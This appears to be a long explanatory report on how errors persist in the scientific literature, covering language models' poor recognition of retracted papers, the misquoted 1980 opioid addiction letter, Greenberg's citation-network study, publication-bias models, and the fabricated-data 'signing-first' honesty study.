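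OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). None of the three recognised the other 125 articles. When a model did recognise a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reason. Less famous retractions would probably be even harder to recognise.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and they wrongly called an article retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers. But because retractions are also rare, most of a model's warnings could still be wrong. If 200 of 100,000 papers are retracted and a model recognises 18% of those, it will identify 36 correctly. At the same rate of false alarms, it will also wrongly flag about 57 papers that have not been retracted.

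The wording of the question may have made the models look worse than they are. Thelwall's instructions were to answer from the title and abstract, and the answer was often that the text gave no sign of a retraction. The models may have used only that text and not what they had learned in training. He also didn't test chatbots that can search the web.

A team led by Konradin Metze tested 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT and Copilot, on 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were other papers of his, and the rest were by different people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch reports that the chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers when the team repeated a question.

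Most people who use a chatbot for research ask what is known about a subject, not whether a paper has been retracted. An earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues suggested that models run offline may never take retractions into account when answering such questions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeating an invalidated claim.

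### Alerts and labels

Reference managers can warn authors when a paper they saved years ago has been retracted. A tool called ReTracker adds retraction information from PubMed to a user's library, and the reference manager Zotero has developed a similar feature, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. There is little evidence of how much these tools reduce citations of retracted papers.

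The best evidence that automatic warnings work comes from Wikipedia, where editors corrected citations of retracted papers sooner if RetractionBot had flagged them. Shi and colleagues controlled for many other features of the papers and pages, but their study was observational, so the flagged citations may have differed in ways they did not control for.

The evidence for clearer labels is mixed. In one study, retracted papers on mental disorders received more citations after retraction if their notices were not freely available. In another, of 114 papers in a Korean database, labelling the web page and the PDF made no significant difference. Neither study assessed whether the later citations were favourable. Labels do seem to help language models. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified the retraction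 in eight of nine attempts when he gave them the full text.

Publishers can also record retractions as standard metadata, the structured information about a paper that databases exchange, so that a program can find a retraction without interpreting a notice. Cochrane's system works this way, using Retraction Watch's data through Crossref. Most such tools check only the papers that an author cites directly. The 2018 dust study relied on the 2012 review, so a tool of this kind would have given a warning only if someone had flagged that review, as Cochrane now does with its own reviews.

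## How citation chains turn weak evidence into accepted fact

Claims that spread through reviews, as the omega-3 claim did, can also change. A guess becomes a finding, or a result about one group of patients becomes a result about everyone. The original authors may have reported their evidence accurately, so the journal has no reason to retract their paper.

### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980, *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter titled *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. Hershel Jick, who ran a database of hospital patients at Boston University Medical Center, had searched it for cases of addiction with his assistant, Jane Porter. Of 39,946 patients, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and considered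 only one major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

Four cases in 11,882 is about one in 3,000. The letter doesn't say how anyone had looked for addiction, how much of the drug patients took or for how long, and with a sample that large, these gaps are a bigger worry than chance. In 2003 Jick told *The New York Times* that the study had not followed patients after they left hospital. The study therefore could not show what happens to people who take opioids at home for months because of a bad back.

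Many authors cited a 1980 letter about opioid addiction in hospital patients as if it applied to patients generally. In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 publications that had cited the letter by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each publication had described it. Of these, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital, so at least 322 did both. Eleven other letters that the same journal printed at around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

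Some authors claimed much more than Porter and Jick had. CBS News quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Another wrote that "studies" had suggested addiction was rare in people with painful conditions, though the source was a single letter.

Mark Sullivan, a pain specialist at the University of Washington, blamed the misquotations on the journal's prestige and the difficulty of finding the letter in the 1980s, when a doctor would have needed a paper copy from a medical library, according to BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*. This may explain the early misquotations, but it explains the later ones less well, because citations rose sharply after 1995 and medical journals were moving online by then.

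Even authors who know about the misuse can misquote the letter. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 review, describes how the letter changed attitudes to opioids, but says that only four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", a period Porter and Jick had not studied.

### How much the letter affected prescribing

Leung and his colleagues, including David Juurlink, who criticized the codeine report, believe this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. But they counted citations and did not measure whether doctors who read the citing papers prescribed more opioids.

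Citations increased after OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, came on the market in 1995, but the timing doesn't show whether one caused the other. The citations may have helped to sell the drug, but the marketing may also have led more authors to write about opioids and look for a reference. In 2007 the manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Doctors could have heard the claim from a sales representative without seeing a citation.

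According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, the manufacturer's statement that fewer than 1% of pain patients became addicted relied on both the letter and a study that had found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* traced 15 scientific articles through an archive of industry documents. The articles appeared in 3,666 documents in support of five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are "rarely" addictive.

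Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter had a profound effect on care by itself, and treat it as an example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. The evidence seems to support no more than this. Yet the stronger claim, that the letter itself had a large effect, is spreading much as the original claim did. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, a 2025 review, calls the letter a "significant catalyst" for the crisis and describes it as an opinion paper, although the letter reported a count of patients.

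### Greenberg's network of 242 papers

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, mapped how researchers came to accept a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce amyloid-beta, a protein fragment associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established.

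In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced citations for the claim that muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis produces amyloid-beta and is injured by it. He searched PubMed for English-language papers that might discuss the claim, read the 766 he found, and kept the 242 that addressed amyloid-beta or the molecules it comes from in this disease. From each paper he copied every statement about the claim and noted the papers cited for it. He sorted the resulting 675 citations into supportive, neutral and critical. He also separated papers that reported data on patients' muscle from reviews and from experiments on animals or cell cultures. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with patient data.

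In the resulting network, each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the paper cited. Greenberg ranked the papers with a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten highest-ranked papers all supported the claim, but only four of them contained data on patients' muscle. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

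Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers, from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers, reported that some of the same molecules appeared in other muscle diseases.

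One of several ways Greenberg says citation distorted this evidence was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to patient data, or about 50 each, while the six critical ones received about two each. The supportive laboratory had never cited one of its own critical papers, although it had made 104 citations to other data on the subject. Researchers who bred mice or grew cells as models of the disease had to argue that the models resembled patients, and for this they cited the supportive papers 31 times and the critical ones once.

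Another was amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the separate routes a reader can follow through references from one paper to another. Suppose that four reviews cite one experiment, ten papers each cite all four reviews, and ten newer papers each cite all ten of those. The network has 144 citations, and 400 paths lead from the newest papers back to the experiment, but the claim still rests on that one experiment.

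In the real network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Of all paths, 95% passed through four reviews by one research group. An author who relied on those reviews would have seen many references to the supportive data and probably none to the critical data, which no review mentioned.

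Authors also cited hypotheses as facts, a practice Greenberg calls citation transmutation. In 1992, researchers wrote that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited this work when stating that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made this claim about timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of the 37 citations they gave for it were to papers that did not discuss timing.

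Some authors reversed the meaning of a paper they cited. One paper had reported neither amyloid-beta nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three reviews cited it as confirmation of the claim, and those citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths over the next ten years.

The same habits appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 proposals that the NIH had funded, and received nine. Eight of the nine contained biased or invented support for the claim.

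Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. Authors may have ignored the papers that disputed it because they thought the work was poor, but nobody had published a criticism of those papers. The supporting papers had technical faults, such as not counting the affected fibres and using reagents that could not reliably distinguish amyloid-beta from the protein it comes from.

He also simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim had acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers also became authorities. But the simulation assumes that authors would have repeated the claim just as often if they had known about the contrary evidence, and some might have dropped it.

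Greenberg chose the claim himself, and it concerns only one disease, so it can't show how common this pattern is, but researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network built from 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies frequently cited one another, but a paper questioning whether the operation works received only two citations. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) examined the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may really be undertreated for pain. By 2014 the idea had appeared in 224 articles, of which 18 contributed to it or questioned it and none tested it empirically.

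A more recent example is *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, which traces one claim about food through 764 documents and another about water through 2,926. It also counts the citation paths that end in a document that gives no source for the claim or does not make it at all.

### How a false claim can win on the published evidence

In Greenberg's network, authors ignored published contrary evidence. Publication bias can mislead even readers who consider every published result, as it probably did with ego depletion. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how this happens.

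In the model, scientists test one claim again and again, and each test gives a positive or a negative result. If the claim is false, a test is still positive with probability α, the false-positive rate. Positive results are always published, and negative ones with probability ρ. The share of published tests that appear to support a false claim is then

α / (α + (1 − α)ρ)

Suppose scientists run 1,000 tests of a false claim with a 5% false-positive rate. They get 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish all of the positive results and 10% of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive and 95 negative results, so about 34% of the published tests support the claim. With a 20% false-positive rate, journals publish 200 positive and 80 negative results, so about 71% support the claim.

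The 10% figure is close to the rate for antidepressants. Among trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers published 37 of the 38 with positive results. Of the 24 with negative results, they published three as negative and five as if they were positive. These trials cover only one class of drugs, and nobody knows the rate for most fields because unpublished results are hard to count.

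Readers in the model start with some belief in the claim and update it after each publication using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α), where α is the false positive rate and β is the false negative rate. Readers know these rates but don't realise that negative results are missing. They accept the claim as fact once their belief rises above a threshold such as 90%, and reject it once their belief falls below the corresponding threshold, in this case 10%.

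With 80% power and a 20% false-positive rate, each positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, and each negative result divides them by four. If 71% of publications are positive, a typical set of ten has seven positive results and three negative ones. A reader who began at even odds would put the odds at 256 to 1 in favour of a false claim.

The table applies the model to a false claim with these error rates and readers who start at even odds.

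| Negative results published | Published tests that are positive | Chance of acceptance at a 90% threshold | Chance of acceptance at a 99.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 86% | 99% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 100% | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |

When journals publish only 10% of negative results, demanding more evidence makes a false claim more likely to be accepted. If the threshold is low, a chance run of negative publications can lead readers to reject the claim early. Raising the threshold makes this less likely, because readers then need many more publications to decide, and most of those support the claim.

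The danger is smaller with a 5% false-positive rate. Only 34% of published tests are positive, but each positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 16, while a negative result divides them by a little less than five. At the 90% threshold, the false claim still becomes accepted about half the time.

These calculations assume that readers know the true false-positive rate. Selective analysis can raise that rate well above the 5% that authors report, so readers give each positive result too much weight. Nissen and colleagues found that if the true rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, some false claims become accepted even when journals publish every negative result.

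In this simplified model, every claim is true or false, all tests have the same error rates, and research continues until readers reach a decision. In practice, scientists often lose interest before then, and they may abandon many false claims without anyone accepting or rejecting them. A false claim about the direction of an effect is also easier to expose, because chance will produce positive results in both directions and a meta-analysis will reveal the conflict.

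Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is well established, because they are more surprising. Nissen and colleagues found that, in their model, this greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted. They limit the model to small facts that scientists consider settled after one or two dozen studies. It doesn't apply to conclusions such as the link between smoking and cancer, which have far more evidence behind them and have survived well-funded attempts to disprove them.

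Nissen and colleagues recommend publishing more negative results. Greenberg's citation network suggests that this is necessary but not enough. Among the published papers he singled out, more were against the amyloid claim than for it, but the supportive papers received nearly all the citations.

### An error with no paper to retract

In the earlier cases, readers could not fully judge Fujii's trials or the codeine report without unpublished records. But anyone who read Porter and Jick's five-sentence letter could have seen that it was about hospital patients, and it still took 37 years for anyone to publish a systematic count of its misuses.

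No editor was clearly responsible for the problem. The journal that published the letter had nothing to retract, since nobody has shown that the count was wrong. The errors were in hundreds of other articles, and many journals would each have had to change a sentence or two to correct them. Few editors would investigate a complaint about one sentence in an introduction, even though many such sentences together may have a serious effect.

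In 2017 *The New England Journal of Medicine* added an editor's note to the letter, warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically" cited it. The note is useful, but it mainly reaches people who look up the letter and can already see what it said. It doesn't reach people who read the claim in a review. Jick told NPR Illinois (2017) that the letter's misuse had caused him "a lot of angst", and that none of the nearly 400 other papers his group had published on drug safety had ended up in such a situation.

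It is also hard to say when such an error has been fully corrected. Leung's group found that in recent years authors had become much less likely to cite the letter approvingly, but the earlier articles that cited it approvingly remain in print without a warning.

### How often citations are inaccurate

Medical researchers have been checking citations against their sources since the 1980s. They usually call an error major if the source does not support the statement at all, and minor if a detail is wrong but the source still supports the main point. In one major error, authors cited a source for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but the source never mentioned the syndrome. In one minor error, authors wrote of 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

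Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of quotation accuracy, which had checked about 32,000 citations. They estimate that 16.9% of citations were inaccurate (confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% had major errors. Authors cite each reference about 1.6 times on average, so an article with 40 references would contain about five citations with major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim.

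Earlier estimates were higher. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the studies they drew on counted all the errors but divided by the number of references, even though authors often cite one reference several times, which inflated the error rate. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted the older studies for this, the estimate fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017) reported 14.5% after a similar adjustment. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over roughly forty years, and journals with higher impact factors had only slightly fewer errors.

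The rates varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any single journal. Judging whether a source supports a statement takes some interpretation, though pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well in the few studies that measured agreement. In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong citations as highly important to the article's message and 74% as moderately important.

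Even a modest error rate compounds over a long chain of citations. If each author relies on the one before, and each step has an 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim has only about a 66% chance of passing through five steps without one. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not, and an author who reads the original can correct earlier mistakes. But in the studies that counted this separately, about 5% of citations were to a review instead of the original work.

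These rates also exclude some of the distortions Greenberg described. They don't count it as an error when an author accurately cites the four supportive myositis papers but ignores the six critical ones, or accurately describes a fabricated trial.

Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read what they cite, and editors to spot-check references and consider using AI to help. They also warn that, besides inventing references, AI could repeat errors already in the literature. The newest citations in their data date from 2022, and they suspect their estimate may be one of the last largely unaffected by AI.

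## The signing-first study and the incentives around correction

No single author or editor was responsible for correcting what people wrote about the 1980 letter on addiction. Corrections can also be slow when responsibility is clear, because the people responsible may have something to lose by making them. In 2012 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, which reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top than at the bottom. In 2020 the authors announced that they no longer trusted the result. The journal retracted the paper 18 months later, after outsiders had found evidence of fabricated data.

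### A cheap way to make people honest

In the first of the paper's three experiments, 101 students solved puzzles for a dollar each, threw away their worksheets and reported their scores on a mock tax form. They did not know that the researchers could still check the worksheets. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% claimed too many puzzles, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second laboratory experiment, with 60 people, gave a similar result. The third used odometer readings that 13,488 customers had supposedly reported to a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed at the bottom. Since higher mileage means a higher premium, the authors concluded that customers who signed at the top had lied less.

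Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, so the idea appealed to governments. Big Think's *A study on “honesty pledges” became famous. Its data was fake* notes that a 2016 report from the Obama administration mentioned the idea. According to BuzzFeed News, the US tax authority credited the method with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in one quarter. But the trial behind that figure added a signature to a form that had none, so it did not test whether the signature's position mattered.

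Bazerman and two Harvard colleagues later tried to use the effect to reduce cheating online. They ran five studies and found no effect, so they asked all the original authors to help repeat the first experiment with 1,235 people. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported that signing first had reduced overclaiming by 1.05 standard deviations in the original experiment but only 0.04 in the new one.

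Kristal and colleagues also found that, in the insurance data, the average odometer readings of the two groups differed by 15,342 miles before anyone had signed anything. This was more than six times the reported effect. With groups this large, random assignment would seldom produce a gap of even 2,000 miles, and they suggested that the randomisation had failed. The 2012 paper had reported only the miles driven between the two readings, so its readers could not have seen the gap.

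*PNAS* asked the authors whether they wanted to retract the 2012 paper. Bazerman later said that only he and Shu strongly favoured retraction, and the group left the paper in place.

### From posted data to retraction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Bazerman reads a draft and questions the insurance data, but a co-author assures him they are accurate |
| 2012 | *PNAS* publishes the paper |
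| March 2020 | The authors publish their failed replication and post the original data |
| July 2021 | Three of the authors ask *PNAS* to retract the paper |
| August 2021 | The blog Data Colada publishes evidence that the insurance data are fabricated |
| September 2021 | *PNAS* retracts the paper |
| Autumn 2021 | Data Colada's authors send Harvard a report on four of Gino's papers, including this one |
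| June 2023 | Harvard asks journals to retract the other three, and Data Colada publishes its evidence |
| August 2023 | Gino sues Harvard and the bloggers |
| May 2025 | Harvard revokes Gino's tenure |
| November 2026 | A judge rules for Harvard on Gino's remaining claims, and she asks him to reconsider one |

The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons write Data Colada. According to Data Colada's *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*, a group of researchers who chose to remain anonymous had found most of the evidence.

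Most drivers cover a moderate distance and a few cover very little or a great deal, but in the spreadsheet every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no one had driven further. The second set of odometer readings contained almost no round numbers. People often round a mileage when they write it down by hand, whereas a random number generator produces a figure ending in three zeros only about once in a thousand. Half of the first set of readings were in one font and half in another, and each reading in the first font had a slightly higher counterpart in the second. Someone had apparently copied thousands of real or invented readings and added a small random number to each.

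All five authors agreed that the data were fabricated. Ariely, the only one who had dealt with the insurer, The Hartford, denied inventing the data and implied that the company was responsible. The Hartford told BuzzFeed News that it had found a record of a small project with Ariely but no data from it. Ariely has since said that an investigation by Duke University, his employer, found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used false data.

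Bazerman had raised his doubts nine years before the data became public, but they had no effect. Once the authors posted the spreadsheet, outsiders found and published the evidence of fabrication within 17 months, without help from the authors or the insurer. The failed replication also helped, because it prompted the authors to post the data and gave others a reason to examine it. But it could not have revealed fabrication, and without the spreadsheet the paper would probably still be regarded as an honest result that did not replicate.

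According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the three authors contacted *PNAS* on 22 July 2021. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators say who handled the data in their joint papers, dates the retraction notice to 13 September, less than eight weeks later.

### The dispute over Gino's experiment

The authors had also posted the data from the first experiment, which Gino had run. In 2023 the three bloggers reported in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had altered this file as well. Excel stores a hidden list of the order in which it calculates a sheet's formulas, and a row keeps its place in that list when someone moves it. According to this list, participant 7 in the sign-at-the-bottom group had originally been between participants 3 and 10 in the control group. Eight rows in the two signing groups were duplicated or out of sequence, and all eight had extreme values that favoured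 the hypothesis. The bloggers could not explain why one row seemed to have moved within its own group, which would not have affected the result.

*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a later report by a forensic analyst Harvard had hired. According to the analyst, a research assistant emailed the data to Gino on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version that had many changed values and 101 participants instead of 98. The assistant later sent her the data again, still without the changes.

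In October 2023 Gino said she had found the correct dataset, which matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated it and backdated the file to 2010. She has denied this in a sworn statement, saying the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her former office. Neither the analyst, who worked for Harvard, nor Simonsohn, whom Gino sued, is a neutral witness.

Gino's suit sought $25 million (Shin, 2023, *Dishonesty expert accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*). In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims against all the defendants, which ended the case against the bloggers (Poets & Quants, 2024). On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous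 evidentiary basis", but emphasised that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct.

Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Gino wants to revive her breach of contract claim and argues that the judge applied the wrong standard. Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending, as is its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence.

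One of her arguments concerns how old a paper can be and still be investigated. Harvard's policy usually limits investigations to the previous six years, and three of the four papers date from 2012 to 2015. Harvard accepted the allegations because she had cited those papers more recently. Universities set such limits because records disappear and memories fade. But if problems take as long to detect as they did in this report's cases, a strict six-year limit would rule out many investigations before anyone had noticed a problem.

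### Who gains and who loses

Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones found in *The Retraction Penalty* (2013) that after a retraction, citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to similar papers. There was no such drop when the author had reported the error. Authors who come forward may have better reputations to begin with, or smaller errors, so the study doesn't prove that reporting an error protects an author's citations. But it suggests that authors have less to fear from admitting an honest mistake than many of them probably think.

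Misconduct damages a career much more than an honest mistake does. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists lost more citations than less prominent ones after a retraction for misconduct, but not after one for an honest mistake. Stern and colleagues reported in 2014 that researchers whom the US Office of Research Integrity had found guilty of misconduct published about 90% fewer papers afterwards. These penalties may deter fraud, but they also give guilty authors, who usually control the data, a strong reason to fight a correction.

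Misconduct can harm a scientist's co-authors even if they did nothing wrong. Hussinger and Pellens estimated in *Guilt by Association* (2019) that earlier collaborators of scientists guilty of misconduct lost about 8% to 9% of their citations. A co-author with doubts must weigh the certain quarrel that raising them would cause against a possible scandal later. Bazerman accepted his colleagues' assurances in 2011 and taught the finding to students and executives. He later wrote that he wished he had worked harder to identify the fraud and retracted the paper promptly.

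Critics find many of the errors in published research and get little reward for it. David Allison and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that they had tried to correct more than 25 published errors before giving up because it took too much time. One journal would have charged them $1,716 to publish a criticism of a paper they considered invalid. Zoé Ziani, who doubted another of Gino's papers as a doctoral student, has written that members of her thesis committee would not approve her dissertation until she removed the criticism.

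Some critics face worse. Gino's suit hung over the bloggers for 13 months, and colleagues raised more than $300,000 for their defence. They won, but a critic without well-known supporters might have withdrawn the accusation. In a separate case, Data Colada postponed a post planned for January 2019 after its authors received an email that they took for a possible death threat. They published a version of it in June 2024. (Legal protection for critics has a cost too, since a false accusation of fraud can end a career.)

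Retracting a paper draws an editor into a dispute, while waiting usually brings no penalty. In 2020 *PNAS* knew that the paper's authors doubted it and that the two insurance groups had differed before the experiment began. If the National Academies' 25-week limit had started then, the journal would have had to decide by early September 2020, a year before it retracted the paper. A failed replication is not grounds for retraction, but the unexplained difference between the groups might have justified an expression of concern.

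Publishers earn money from papers through fees or subscriptions, but nothing from corrections. Large-scale cleanup can be expensive. Wiley reported an $18 million fall in revenue related to Hindawi in late 2023, and then dropped the Hindawi name. Ignoring the paper mills would also have been risky, because indexes had begun to remove affected journals and authors need their papers indexed.

A university that investigates its own professor may lose a prominent researcher and their grants, and the professor may sue. Harvard took about 20 months from the bloggers' report to its retraction requests and has since spent more than three years in court. Doing too little can also be costly. In 2019 Duke paid $112.5 million to settle a claim that a laboratory had used false data to win federal grants, and the former employee who brought the case received about $34 million. But such a case requires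 public money and an insider with evidence, so the threat of one is weak for most unsound research.

Funders seem to have the most to gain from correction because they pay for the wasted work, but the savings they can see are small. Stern and colleagues estimated direct NIH spending on papers retracted for misconduct at about $58 million over two decades, less than 1% of the agency's budget. That estimate excludes later research based on those papers and all the unsound papers that no journal has retracted. Still, an official who compares the visible savings with the cost of an inquiry may reasonably spend the money on new research.

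### A model of laboratories that compete to publish

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath asked what happens to research methods when careers depend on the number of publications. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), they simulated 100 laboratories that test ideas, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. The false-positive rate is

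α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

where W is statistical power, and the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given turn is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

With 80% power and no replications, these formulas give the following results.

| Effort | Studies per 100 turns | False-positive rate | Positive results per 100 turns | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
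| 10 | 80 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

Only positive results from new studies get published, so the least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one in the table. It runs more studies, but most of its advantage comes from false positives.

Each turn, the program closes one of the older laboratories. It then picks ten at random, and the one with the most points from publishing founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. This represents successful scientists training students who go on to run their own groups. Effort starts at 75 and falls nearly to the minimum, although no one in the model cheats or knows that standards are falling. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power change, both power and false positives rose, because a laboratory that calls more results positive gets more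 true positives and more false ones.

They then made some of the studies replications. A new positive result earned one point and a replication half a point, while a laboratory lost 100 points if someone else failed to replicate its result. Effort still fell when half of all studies were replications, but more slowly.

To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories without letting the methods change. With replication, the careless laboratories did worse on average, but some escaped being caught and had the highest scores. In the program, the top scorer founds a new laboratory, so those few mattered more than the average. Escaping is not unusual, because about 37% of results would never be tested if replicators picked them at random, even with an average of one replication per published result.

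The model leaves out much of what keeps scientists careful. Its laboratories can't build a reputation for reliability, and nobody reads a paper before deciding whom to hire. Replicators don't target suspicious results, and no one checks data or investigates fraud. The formula linking effort to output is also assumed rather than measured. The simulation therefore shows that competition for publications could be enough to lower standards, but it doesn't show whether this has happened.

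Smaldino and McElreath's evidence fits stagnation better than decline. They reviewed surveys of statistical power in the behavioural sciences spanning about 50 years and found that power to detect small effects averaged 24% and did not improve. SCORE's replications also showed no clear trend, although they covered only papers from 2009 to 2018. Opposing pressures, such as scientists' pride in their work and stricter journals, may have offset the selection for output.

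### The case for leaving bad papers alone

Some scientists think this matters less than it seems, because researchers ignore most unsound papers. Many papers get only a handful of citations, and correcting them would take time that could go to new research. Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer used simulations to argue that it is more efficient to publish findings first and replicate only those that attract interest. On this view, a low replication rate across the literature is tolerable.

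The argument is sound for papers that nobody uses, but someone has to test the popular ones. By 2020, 345 peer-reviewed publications had cited the signing-first paper. Yet Kristal and colleagues knew of only one published trial outside their own work that directly compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom. A British local authority had run it on tax forms and found no significant difference. Academics kept citing the claim and at least one insurer used it, but almost no one checked it. The same was true of several earlier cases, including the omega-3 trial and Fujii's work after the warning of 2000. Spending less effort on obscure papers would make sense if editors and funders redirected it to influential ones, but they have no routine for doing so.

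### What the reforms have achieved

Reviewers assess a registered report before the data exist, and the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because authors choose this format for ideas they already doubt, especially replications, but it is so large that selective publication and analysis must also have contributed. In the Smaldino and McElreath model, publishing regardless of results would remove much of the reward for false positives. Researchers could still invent the data after the journal had agreed to publish.

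Rules on data sharing are more useful against fabrication and error, provided that they require authors to post the data. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it, and received it for only 122 (6.8%). Hardwicke and colleagues found that after the journal *Cognition* made sharing compulsory, the proportion of its articles with data that seemed usable rose from about 6% to 49%. They checked 35 of those articles and found 13 with at least one number they could not reproduce, even with the authors' help, although none of the discrepancies seemed to seriously affect the conclusions. The study had no comparison journal, but a general trend alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

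Data Colada argued in an earlier post that several well-known fraud investigations in psychology would probably have failed without the raw data. Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia* supports this, since he found false data far more often when he had the spreadsheet. Forgers will presumably learn to make better spreadsheets, and some data about patients or customers can't be made public. Journals could still require authors to give such data to an editor or a secure archive.

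Paying people to find errors is the least tested of these reforms. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bern began a programme called ERROR, which pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus based on how serious the errors are. Journals seldom reward critics this way. But the programme plans to check only about 100 papers over four years and needs the authors' consent, which someone with fabricated data is unlikely to give. There is no evidence yet that it leads to errors being found sooner.

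Posted data and paid checks also have little effect on what happens after someone finds a problem. Data Colada gave Harvard its evidence about the first signing experiment in autumn 2021. It did not publish that evidence until June 2023, though the spreadsheet had been online since 2020.

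## AI research assistants trained on approval

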